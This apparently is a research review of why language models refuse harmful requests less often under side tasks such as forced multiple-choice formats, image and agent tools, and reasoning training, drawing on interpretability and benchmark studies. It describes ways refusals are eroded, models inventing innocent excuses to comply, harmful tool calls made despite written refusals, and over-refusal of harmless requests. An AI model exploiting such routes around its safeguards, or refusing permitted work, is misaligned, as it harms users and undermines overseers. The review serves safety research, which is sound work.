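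The timing suggests that requiring a letter keeps the refusal from starting, whereas Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast route to a letter pre-empts the slower build-up of a refusal. The refusal starts to build in open-ended answers about four layers before the letter takes over in multiple-choice ones. If it also started to build in the multiple-choice version, the lens should show some trace of it at layers 11 to 14, but it shows none.

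However, the method may partly explain that flat line. The researchers trained a separate lens for each format. The multiple-choice lens was trained to match final predictions that were nearly always letters, so it may have learned to give "I" a low probability at every layer. Training one lens on both formats would make the comparison fairer.

### Near the harmless end at layer 11

The refusal direction gives a view of the same layers that doesn't depend on the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues computed it from a separate collection of prompts and measured how closely Llama's activations pointed along it:

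cosine similarity = (h · r) ÷ (length of h × length of r)

The result is 1 if the activation h and the refusal direction r point the same way, and 0 if they are at right angles. These are the averages at layer 11, where the direction was clearest:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about .34 |
| Usually refused questions, open-ended | .11 to .12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | about .035 |
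| Harmless prompts | about .03 |

At layer 11, the open-ended questions sit about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones, while the multiple-choice versions sit only about 2% of the way. A model computes its layers in order, so nothing at layers 15 to 18, where the answer letter becomes visible to the lens, can have caused this difference. Whatever the format does to refusal therefore starts before the lens can detect the letter.

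A lower cosine doesn't always mean a weaker refusal signal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, moving a request from (5, 3) to (2, 7) left its refusal score at 5.8 but lowered its cosine from .99 to .80, because the activation became longer in an unrelated direction. Added length could explain the whole difference in Llama only if the multiple-choice activations were about three times as long as the open-ended ones. That seems unlikely, but reporting the scores as well as the cosines would rule it out.

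Qwen's results were much weaker. Its cosines were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### Switching off the heads that favour letters

These measurements show that letter answers and refusals occur with different internal states, but not that one suppresses the other. Epifantsev and colleagues tested for suppression by intervening on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ranked Llama's heads by how much each directly raised the scores of the four letters, then switched off the top ten.

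On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, switching off the heads that produce the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about .77 to .65 and raised the probability of "I" from about .007 to .05. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little. The letter-producing heads therefore help keep Llama from answering with "I".

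The effect is small, though. Without the instruction to give a letter, the probability of "I" was about .5, so switching off the heads restored less than a tenth of the probability lost to the instruction. The heads are also in around layers 24 to 31, too late to explain the difference at layer 11.

Some of the rise may be arithmetic. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes the other tokens more likely. Suppose the four letters together have a probability of .98, "I" has .007 and everything else has .013. If switching off the heads cuts the letters to .86 and does nothing else, every other token becomes seven times as likely and "I" reaches .049, even though the heads weren't acting on refusal at all. Comparing "I" with "The", the most common first word when Llama didn't refuse, can test this. If "I" rises by a larger factor than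 "The", the heads were holding back refusal in particular.

The result also failed to replicate in Qwen, where the letter was much harder to suppress and the refusal didn't return. The refusal didn't return in Llama either when the system message required a letter. The causal evidence therefore comes from one small model under one version of the prompt. There is better evidence that the instruction affects behaviour, because that effect appeared in both models and with several wordings.

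### Is there any room to refuse?

One objection is that a model required to answer with a single letter can't refuse without breaking the format, so its failure to refuse is uninformative.

The objection limits what we can conclude about safety from a multiple-choice score. One letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, so a model could sometimes reasonably refuse only the open-ended version. A model that never refuses in the letter format might still refuse reliably when asked in ordinary words, as Llama did for some questions. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

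But some models break format instructions. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six open models survey questions about public issues, with instructions of varying strictness. Stricter instructions generally led to fewer refusals but didn't eliminate them. Llama 2 7B, one of the most cautious models of its time, also refused every question in a set about moral scenarios, although the prompt asked for just one letter. Scoring by letter probabilities would have recorded an answer to every question in that set.

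Testing the conflict on harmless questions helps show how much of it concerns safety. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply with only A or B. They counted how often a model pointed out the problem or gave the right sum anyway. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 65% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 43% of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B never did. Llama 3.1 8B still never did so when warned that the right answer might be missing, although it chose correctly 84% of the time when one option was right.

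This same Llama model, which stopped refusing the hazardous questions, kept to the letter format even when that meant giving a wrong answer to a sum. Its behaviour on the hazardous questions may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow formats rigidly. The format still competed with refusal. With the question and options unchanged, the demand for a letter cut the probability of "I" by a factor of ten, and a model that gave refusal strict priority would have broken the format. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model would still have answered if the format had allowed it to decline.

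### Adding a way to decline

Chen, Wu and colleagues come closer to answering this in *When Choices Become Risks* (2026). They tested 14 models on 300 harmful requests in Chinese and English, both as open-ended questions and as forced choices with no option to decline. Averaged over the models, the share of answers containing concrete harmful detail rose from about 5% to just over 50% in one forced-choice format. Answers that were only a letter didn't count towards this share, so the models had room to write a refusal instead.

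A required format is evidently not enough to displace refusal in every model. On a broader measure of harmful compliance, the models' highest rates in English ranged from 4.3% for GPT-5 to 99.7% for Qwen3-8B.

Chen and colleagues then added an explicit option to refuse and left everything else in the English prompts unchanged. These are the rates of harmful compliance:

| Model | No refusal option | Refusal option |
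|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

Adding a refusal option to the answer format removed most of the harmful answers for five of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in 33.3%, so the lack of a refusal option can't be the main reason it complies. Nearly all the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from this model, so that evidence may not apply to models that do use a refusal option.

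The other remedy was a safety preamble, a system message that emphasised safety. It cut GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same drop as with the refusal option, although the user's message still offered no way to decline. GPT-4o could therefore refuse without a special option. The refusal option may have worked partly by reminding the model that it could refuse, much as asking for a safety check did in the translation experiment by Chu and colleagues. Testing a neutral fifth option, such as "none of these", would help to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of having another answer to choose. Both remedies also need testing on harmless multiple-choice questions, because a model that refused too readily would look just as safe in these figures.

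When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, the model began to refuse harmless ones too. The researchers then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with answers, all in the same format. Compliance with 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless questions. With only 60 harmful questions, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 5%. The improvement suggests that Llama had seen too few examples of refusal in this format. It doesn't show that the training would carry over to other formats, because the researchers trained and tested on the same one.

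Giving a model a safe option doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. *Fake Alignment* (2023) reports that some early chat models answered open-ended safety questions almost perfectly but did poorly on multiple-choice versions that included a correct answer. But when Jaipersaud and Creager offered refusal as one of two letters, their model chose harm less often than it did through tool calls.

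Stricter formats don't always make a model less safe. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four models that took customers' orders, and compared prompting alone with a schema that forced the output into fixed fields. None of the models accepted a larger share of unsafe orders with the schema, and for Llama 3.1 8B the share fell from 13.3% to 8.3%. Accepting an unsafe order is a different failure from answering a harmful request, but the result suggests that not every required format threatens refusal. How strict the format is probably matters less than whether it has a place for a refusal and whether the model has learned to use it.

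## Do models refuse less when they use tools?

Unlike some required formats, a tool usually leaves the model room to refuse. Suppose Dana has written a secret in tiny letters under Saturday on the kitchen calendar, and Maya photographs the calendar and asks the assistant what is happening that evening. The assistant can zoom in any number of times and still write its answer in its own words. If it keeps the secret when it has only the photograph but reveals it after zooming in, it could have declined both times. However, it may have been unable to read the entry before zooming in, so a test of tools also has to check whether the tool changed what the model could see.

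### Eleven models and four tools

Takehi and colleagues gave 11 models 7,937 harmful requests from three benchmarks, or standard test sets. Each request pairs an image with a question, such as a picture of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same. Without tools, the model reasoned about the request and answered it. With tools, it could do the same, or it could call tools and reason about each result until it was ready to answer. The four tools zoomed in on part of the image, listed what was in it, read any text in it, or ran Python code on it. Using them is a side task that is harmless in itself.

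These are the refusal failure rates in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7 | 51.3 | +12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 | +10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5 | 36.9 | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 39.8 | +5.2 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3 | 71.2 | +4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 | +4.7 |
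| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7 | 43.8 | +3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4 | 42.1 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | +2.3 |

With tools, the failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% of the rate without tools. Every model failed more often with tools on every benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5 went from 41.1% to 41.5%. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest relative rise, 68.7%, going from 24.9% to 42.0% on another. Models that refused reliably without tools were affected too. On the benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 did best, its rate rose from 8.7% to 13.7%.

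The rise was significant by McNemar's test for all 33 combinations of model and benchmark, but the counts behind those tests don't always match the reported rates. On one benchmark of 2,241 requests, Qwen3-VL stopped refusing 324 requests when it had tools and began refusing 224 others. That is a net change of 100 requests, or 4.5 percentage points, whereas the reported rates differ by 16 points. Across all models and benchmarks, the counts imply an average rise of about 5 points. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size for any one model is less certain.

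The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.2 labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer with a warning, or an unsafe answer. If Takehi and colleagues counted only the unsafe answers as failures, some responses that gave help with a warning were counted as refusals. The "unsafe" label also covers responses that miss the risk and answer "related content", so a model that only described the picture might count as having failed to refuse. People agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97 of 100 responses, but they used the same three labels, so their agreement doesn't show whether the labels measure refusal.

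### The prompt and the software

A model needs some instructions in order to use tools, and these might reduce refusals by themselves. Takehi and colleagues therefore gave the five commercial models a short prompt and a longer, structured one, each in a version with tools and a version without:

| Prompt | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.0 | 25.8 | +3.8 |
| Structured | 22.1 | 26.3 | +4.2 |

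Changing the prompt's structure moved the failure rate by at most 0.5 points, so the structure explains little of the effect. However, even the short prompt told the model to use its tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them.

The effect also appears outside the software that Takehi and colleagues wrote to run the tools. Google offers a version of Gemini 3 Flash with its own image tools, called Agentic Vision. This version failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. The gap of about 15 percentage points is larger than any in the main experiment, but the researchers couldn't control Google's tools, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

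### Does the harmful request get buried?

Takehi and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is context dilution, in which harmless tool results accumulate between the request and the answer and reduce the request's influence.

To test this, researchers took requests that a model had refused without tools and grouped them by how many tools the model called when tools were available. The failure rate was close to zero when the model called none, and it rose with one, two, and three or more calls. All 11 models showed this tendency.

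The weakness of this test is that the model chooses how many tool calls to make. Zooming in is useful to a model that is going to help but not to one that is going to refuse, so the number of calls may be a result of the model's tendency to answer rather than a cause of it.

Selecting requests that the model refused once makes this worse. Suppose tools have no effect on refusals, and a model has refused 100 requests. Eighty are clear cases, which it fails to refuse 1% of the time. The other 20 are borderline cases, which it fails to refuse 40% of the time but happened to refuse on this occasion. When the model is given tools, it responds to the clear cases without calling them and uses them to look more closely at the borderline ones. The failure rate is then 1% without calls and 40% with calls, although the tools had no effect. This is regression to the mean, in which items chosen for an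 extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

How much this matters depends on how stable the answers are. Takehi and colleagues say that the commercial models' answers hardly varied when repeated, but they give no figures. Some requests were evidently borderline, since GPT-5.4 failed to refuse roughly 410 of the 4,016 requests in the largest benchmark without tools but refused 115 of those when it had tools. The overall comparison between answers with and without tools doesn't have this problem, because it includes every request. To test dilution properly, researchers would set the number of calls at random, choose the requests using one set of answers without tools, and measure the baseline on another such set.

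### Restating the request

For the second test of dilution, Takehi and colleagues waited until a model that had called at least one tool gave its final answer. They then discarded that answer, showed the model the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer with no further tool calls. The added message didn't mention safety. The refusal failure rate fell for every model on every benchmark, by 7.6% on average.

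Takehi and colleagues don't say whether the 7.6% fall is relative or in percentage points. The average rate was about 38.0% with tools and about 32.3% without. A relative fall of 7.6% would lower the rate with tools by 2.9 points to 35.1%, undoing about half of the rise. A fall of 7.6 points would lower it to 30.4%, below the rate without tools. Takehi and colleagues describe the remedy as partial, so the relative reading is more likely.

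Restating the request makes it more prominent, but it also gives the model a second attempt with tools switched off. The restated question also arrives as a new user message, so it looks more like a plain question, the format in which models refuse most often. A control could discard the first answer, switch the tools off and ask for a final answer in neutral words without repeating the question. If failures fell just as much, dilution wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

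The remedy of restating the request requires one extra response each time the model has used a tool. Takehi and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results can't show whether restating the request also makes models refuse harmless ones.

### A zoom that does nothing

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether models answer more often with tools because they can see more detail in the image. They gave models only a zoom tool, which either worked or returned the original image unchanged. The average failure rate was 34.0% with the working tool and 34.2% with the fake one. Since models refused about as often in both cases, the extra detail is unlikely to explain why they answer more often with tools.

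The fake zoom is also relevant to dilution. It shows the model the original image again, as the restatement did, but doesn't repeat the question, and it didn't reduce failures compared with the working zoom. If restating works by making the request prominent again, the repeated question probably matters more than the repeated image.

Takehi and colleagues conclude that calling a tool matters more than what it returns. This slightly overstates the result, because they compare two versions of the zoom tool with each other, not with a model without tools. The averages for both versions are closer to the 32.3% without tools than to the 38.0% with all four tools. If all these averages cover the same 11 models, the other three tools, which mostly return text, might contribute much of the effect.

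### How the answer begins

The second explanation is focus displacement, in which reporting what the tools found takes the place of attending to safety. Takehi and colleagues looked for signs of it in how responses begin. A response that helps the user naturally contains more description, so they used only requests that the model refused both with and without tools:

| How the refusal begins | Without tools | With tools |
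|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 18.6% | 52.3% |
| Statement of a safety concern | 25.8% | 10.3% |
| Direct refusal | 55.6% | 37.4% |

Descriptions displaced safety statements as the most common opening, but every response in this table is still a refusal. Opening words are also an indirect measure of attention. If the assistant has just zoomed in on Maya's calendar, it may say what it looked at before explaining that it can't discuss Saturday. The longer prompt asked for a detailed description of the image in both conditions, and models may have followed that instruction more closely when tools gave them something to describe.

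The labels are also a problem. Takehi and colleagues call the third category "direct refusal", but they told the judge to put refusals under safety concerns and to use the third label only for sentences that engage with the request. If the judge followed these instructions, the fall from 55.6% to 37.4% is not a fall in direct refusals. Descriptions rose whether or not the judge followed them.

A cleaner test would keep the tool results identical and vary only whether the model must report them in its final answer. Focus displacement predicts fewer refusals when the model must report the results, while dilution predicts no difference, because the same amount of text separates the request from the answer in both cases.

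### Agents that read only text

Several experiments with text-only agents also found that models refused less often with tools. These experiments are not exact replications, because calling a tool in them may be the harmful act rather than a harmless side task. Their tools can usually carry out the harmful request itself, for instance by moving money or altering a record.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates the steps that the work on images left together. The researchers gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat, then with tools visible but an instruction to answer in prose, and finally with an instruction to call a tool. For four of the models, these are the shares of requests refused, so here higher is safer:

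| Model | Ordinary chat | Tools visible | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had only small, inconsistent effects on refusals. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points. Accumulated tool results probably did not cause the fall, because it appears when the tools are merely listed. The size of the fall is less certain because a language model judged the chat answers, while a program scored the conditions with tools by looking for calls to the harmful functions.

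This seems to conflict with the near-zero failure rate that Takehi and colleagues found when models had tools but didn't call them. But those models chose not to call a tool, perhaps often because they were already refusing, whereas models in the text experiment complied by calling the tool.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, also found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent, when the input also contained a role description, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. Adding harmless text of about the same length instead had a much smaller effect on how well the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This is further evidence that longer input alone does not explain the drop in refusals.

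In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's refusals in chat carry over to its actions. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used 20 fixed rules to detect unsafe tool calls, such as a call that requests protected patient data. When models had tools, they made unsafe calls on between 9.8% (Command R 7B) and 51.9% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they refused in chat.

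They selected requests by a single refusal, so some of these failures may again be regression to the mean. The wording also differed, since only the versions with tools named specific tools. Still, the figures suggest that for some models, a refusal in chat is a weak predictor of whether they will make unsafe calls. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all the harmful requests and refused 75.3% of them in chat, so it made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it hadn't refused in chat, not much more than the 51.9% for those it had.

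Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. This low rate isn't clear evidence of caution, because the model also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

A model can refuse in its text and still make the harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open models and found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. Reading the final answer is enough when the tools only zoom in on pictures, but an agent that can send money needs a check on its tool calls.

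The reasoning-and-tools program that Gringras tested lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points, though the study's measure of safety covered more than refusals of harmful requests.

### What developers report

Newer models may refuse more consistently when they have tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm in requests to agents and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI used difficult examples drawn from real use and assessed the model's actions as well as its final response. Astra also generally did better on disallowed requests that combine text and images, apart from a statistically insignificant decline on hate. These tests measure safe behaviour, and a model can behave safely without refusing.

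Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 refuses the same requests with and without tools. Comparing a new model with its predecessor doesn't show whether tools make the new model refuse less. For example, if an old model failed to refuse 20% of harmful requests without tools and 26% with them, and a new model fails on 10% and 16%, the new model is safer in both conditions, but tools still raise its failure rate by 6 percentage points.

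## Which explanation fits the evidence?

Tools, answer formats and extra instructions have little in common, except that they are harmless and that models often refuse less when they are present. At least five explanations have been proposed or suggest themselves. In Maya's case, each describes a different way for "party at Dana's" to end up in the planner:

- Outweighing: the assistant registers that the answer would spoil the surprise, but a complete planner counts for more.
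- Dilution: the planner adds so much harmless text that the question about Saturday has less influence on the answer.
- Early commitment: the assistant starts filling in fields before a refusal has formed.
- Lost recognition: once the question comes with a planner, the assistant no longer registers that the answer would give away the secret.
- Narrow learning: the assistant learned to keep secrets in conversation, and what it learned doesn't extend to forms.

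Lost recognition matters most for the diagnosis, because it would mean that the model's priorities hadn't shifted at all.

### Two positions in one prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues tested where three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) represent harm. Software adds a few formatting tokens after a user's message to mark where it ends. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the message and at the last formatting token, just before the model starts to answer.

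At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then took the model's mistakes and measured which average each mistake was closer to:

s = cosine(h, refused harmful average) − cosine(h, answered harmless average)

The model's mistakes are useful here because harmfulness and refusal don't occur together in them. If the model answers a harmful instruction, a positive s means that the activation h reflects the harm, and a negative s means that h reflects the upcoming answer.

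At the end of the instruction, the model's activations mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful instruction or refuse a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

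Adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models. The difference between the directions was clearer when the researchers subtracted each one from harmful instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The model began to answer no when they subtracted the harmfulness direction, but still answered yes when they subtracted the refusal direction.

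A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, because the representation must also produce a tendency to refuse. Something can weaken that step without changing the representation. For example, Maya's assistant might represent the party as a secret at the end of her question but still tend towards filling in the field by the time it starts writing.

How often this happens varies a lot between models. Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a detector, treating any positive score as a warning. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful instructions that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% of those Llama 3 had answered and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, over 40% of the failures in each of the two newer models could be due to lost recognition of harm. The researchers acknowledge that zero may not be the right cutoff, so the models may still have recognised some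 of the missed instructions as harmful. None of these instructions came with a side task.

### The same harm, a higher threshold

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing whether a side task stops models from recognising harm. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues found that eight open models refused less often when tools were visible, and compared the models' activations for the same requests in chat and with tools. They could read a request's harmfulness from the activations in both settings, but the level of harm at which the models refused was substantially higher with tools.

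Suppose a model refuses requests with a harm score above 3 in chat, but only those above 5 when it has tools. If it gives a request a score of 4 in both settings, it will refuse in chat and comply when it has tools.

This is good evidence against lost recognition as the main reason tools reduce refusals. However, a model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones using activations from Llama 3 8B. The classifiers were about 99.7% accurate for two versions of the model that the researchers had trained to respond safely, and just as accurate for the base model, which had no such training. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have relied partly on topic or phrasing. Either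 way, the base model result shows that a model won't necessarily refuse a harmful prompt just because a classifier can identify the prompt as harmful from the model's activations.

Rodríguez and colleagues also identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting, chat and tool use. In the seven models that use all their parameters for every word, disabling one setting's neurons weakened the harm signal in that setting more than disabling the other setting's neurons or a random set. The signal therefore depends on partly different neurons in the two settings. This would fit narrow learning if safety training took place mostly in chat and strengthened the link to refusal mainly for the neurons active there, but the experiment didn't examine training.

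### Harmless training, harmful answers

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) kept the requests the same and compared open models before and after developers trained them to reason through problems in mathematics, science or code. The models had already learned to refuse before this training. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time.

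The models could still recognise harm after the extra training. When Yong and Bach had three of the reasoning models label requests as safe or unsafe, 95% to 99% of the labels were correct. But when answering requests, the models often included an excuse in their reasoning, such as an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Maya's assistant might similarly reason that she has probably heard about the party already. Depending on the model, such excuses preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal.

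To find out what the excuses did, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B, a Qwen model further trained on about 1,000 reasoning problems. They computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored much higher on compliance than the original Qwen model. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, a sentence with an excuse then raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both changes were close to zero.

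Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction just after the excuse also brought refusals back, and adding it more strongly brought back more of them.

No single explanation fits all the evidence. Compliance rose before the reasoning began, which a loss of harm recognition doesn't explain. Perceived harmfulness then fell during the reasoning, which is at least a partial loss of recognition, even though the models could label the requests correctly when asked. Raising perceived harmfulness restored refusals, so the link from perceived harm to refusal still worked.

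A made-up example shows how the two changes can combine. Suppose a model refuses when perceived harm exceeds its tendency to comply, and harm starts at 8 and compliance at 2. Training raises compliance to 6, and the model still refuses. An excuse then raises compliance to 7 and lowers harm to 6, so the model answers. Without the training, the same excuse would have left harm at 6 and compliance at 3, and the model would have refused.

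The steering result is less conclusive than it looks. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so steering might have restored refusals regardless of why the model had stopped refusing. The general rise in compliance may also better explain the 40% to 80% of harmful answers that were not preceded by an excuse.

### A refusal learned as a fixed sentence

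According to the narrow-learning explanation, the problem originates in safety training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that refusals are repetitive. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in only about 1% of responses.

They suspected that models learn such refusals as a fixed string of words with little connection to the request. To test this, they trained a model to respond to harmful instructions in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, or a safe response written for each instruction. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful instructions it hadn't trained on. It never matched the individually written responses nearly as closely, partly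 because the measure compares wording and a sentence that never changes is easier to reproduce.

A second measurement, the size of the gradient, avoids this problem. The gradient is the change to a model's weights computed from a training example. For the same four harmful prompts, its size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for responses written for each prompt. Learning a fixed refusal seems to require a large and unusual adjustment, much like learning an arbitrary string. However, four prompts is a very small sample, and the responses also differed in length.

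Zhang and colleagues call the fixed refusal an "outlier", a pattern that is easy to learn and overwrite. They trained two safety-trained models further on mathematics problems and measured the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests before and after. The rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model that had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model that had learned explanations tied to each request.

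This helps explain why refusals don't survive further training, but a side task doesn't change the weights. A fixed refusal sentence should be easy to produce for any harmful request, whatever its form. If refusal is narrow, the sentence itself is less likely to be the reason than what triggers it. Maya's assistant may always use the same words to keep a secret, but only when the question arrives as ordinary conversation. Researchers could test the outlier account by giving side tasks to both of these models. If the account extends to side tasks, the model with fixed refusals should lose more of its refusals.

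The experiment by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence for a narrow trigger, because a little training in the multiple-choice format restored Llama's refusals.

### Many directions, one control

If a model had learned a separate refusal for each kind of task, its internal representations of refusal should differ between tasks. Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared these representations in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* by placing texts in twelve task frames, such as translating a sentence or listing its keywords, and computing refusal directions separately for each task.

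In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of task directions for refusals of harmful requests but only 46.9% for over-refusals, so over-refusals depended much more on the task. The gap was much smaller in the other two models, at 78.9% against 74.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and 73.5% against 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B.

The consistency of harmful-request refusals counts against the simplest form of narrow learning. But the researchers computed those directions from requests that the models had refused, and refusals may look alike when they occur yet still fail to occur in some tasks. The task did affect how often Llama refused: it wrongly refused 36.7% of the harmless translation prompts but only 0.5% of the prompts that asked it to shuffle the words of a text, although the number of prompts differed between tasks. A harmless task can therefore come with more refusals as well as fewer.

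Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal and other non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the models declined. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly finds that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety have separate directions, which affect the reason the model gives.

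These results suggest a test that nobody seems to have run, which could show whether a side task weakens the component that all refusals share or only the part specific to safety. Researchers could add the same side task to harmful requests and to harmless requests that the model can't fulfil, such as a question about a document it hasn't received. If the model then declines both kinds less often, the side task probably weakens refusal in general. If it declines only the harmful requests less often, it becomes more likely that the side task outweighs the safety goal or keeps the model from recognising the harm.

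### Quick answers and long contexts

Early commitment is most plausible when the model has to answer at once. When a question had to be answered with a letter, Epifantsev and colleagues restored a small part of Llama's tendency to refuse by switching off the attention heads that favoured letters.

Reasoning models can also commit to refusing or complying early, in the reasoning they write before the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* In distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, they found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. A side task might therefore affect refusal because the reasoning opens with the planner instead of the secret, though their experiment didn't include side tasks. *Beyond a Single Direction*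 (2026) reports that the reasoning and the activations jointly determine refusal, and that steering the activations works less well when the reasoning stays fixed.

Early commitment is less convincing for tools, because nothing about a tool fixes the first word of the final answer.

Dilution, by contrast, needs a lot of text. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that a refusal-related signal weakened as unrelated reasoning grew longer. This fits Takehi and colleagues' finding that restating the request after tool calls made models refuse more often. A one- or two-sentence instruction adds too little text for dilution to be a likely cause.

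### Comparing the five

| Explanation | Prediction | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | More important side tasks lower refusal more | One model weighed the importance of its goal against the severity of harm (Jaipersaud and Creager) | Irrelevant instructions lower refusal too (*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*) |
| Dilution | More harmless text lowers refusal, whatever it says | Restating the request reduced failures in all 11 models (Takehi and colleagues) | Refusals fall when tools are only listed (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*) |
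| Early commitment | Blocking the early answer restores refusal | Switching off letter heads restored a little refusal in Llama (Epifantsev and colleagues) | The refusal signal was already weak before the letter appeared, and Qwen's refusals barely returned (Epifantsev and colleagues) |
| Lost recognition | The harm signal falls along with refusal | Perceived harmfulness fell after an excuse (Yong and Bach) | Harm stayed readable with tools, but the threshold for refusal rose (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*) |
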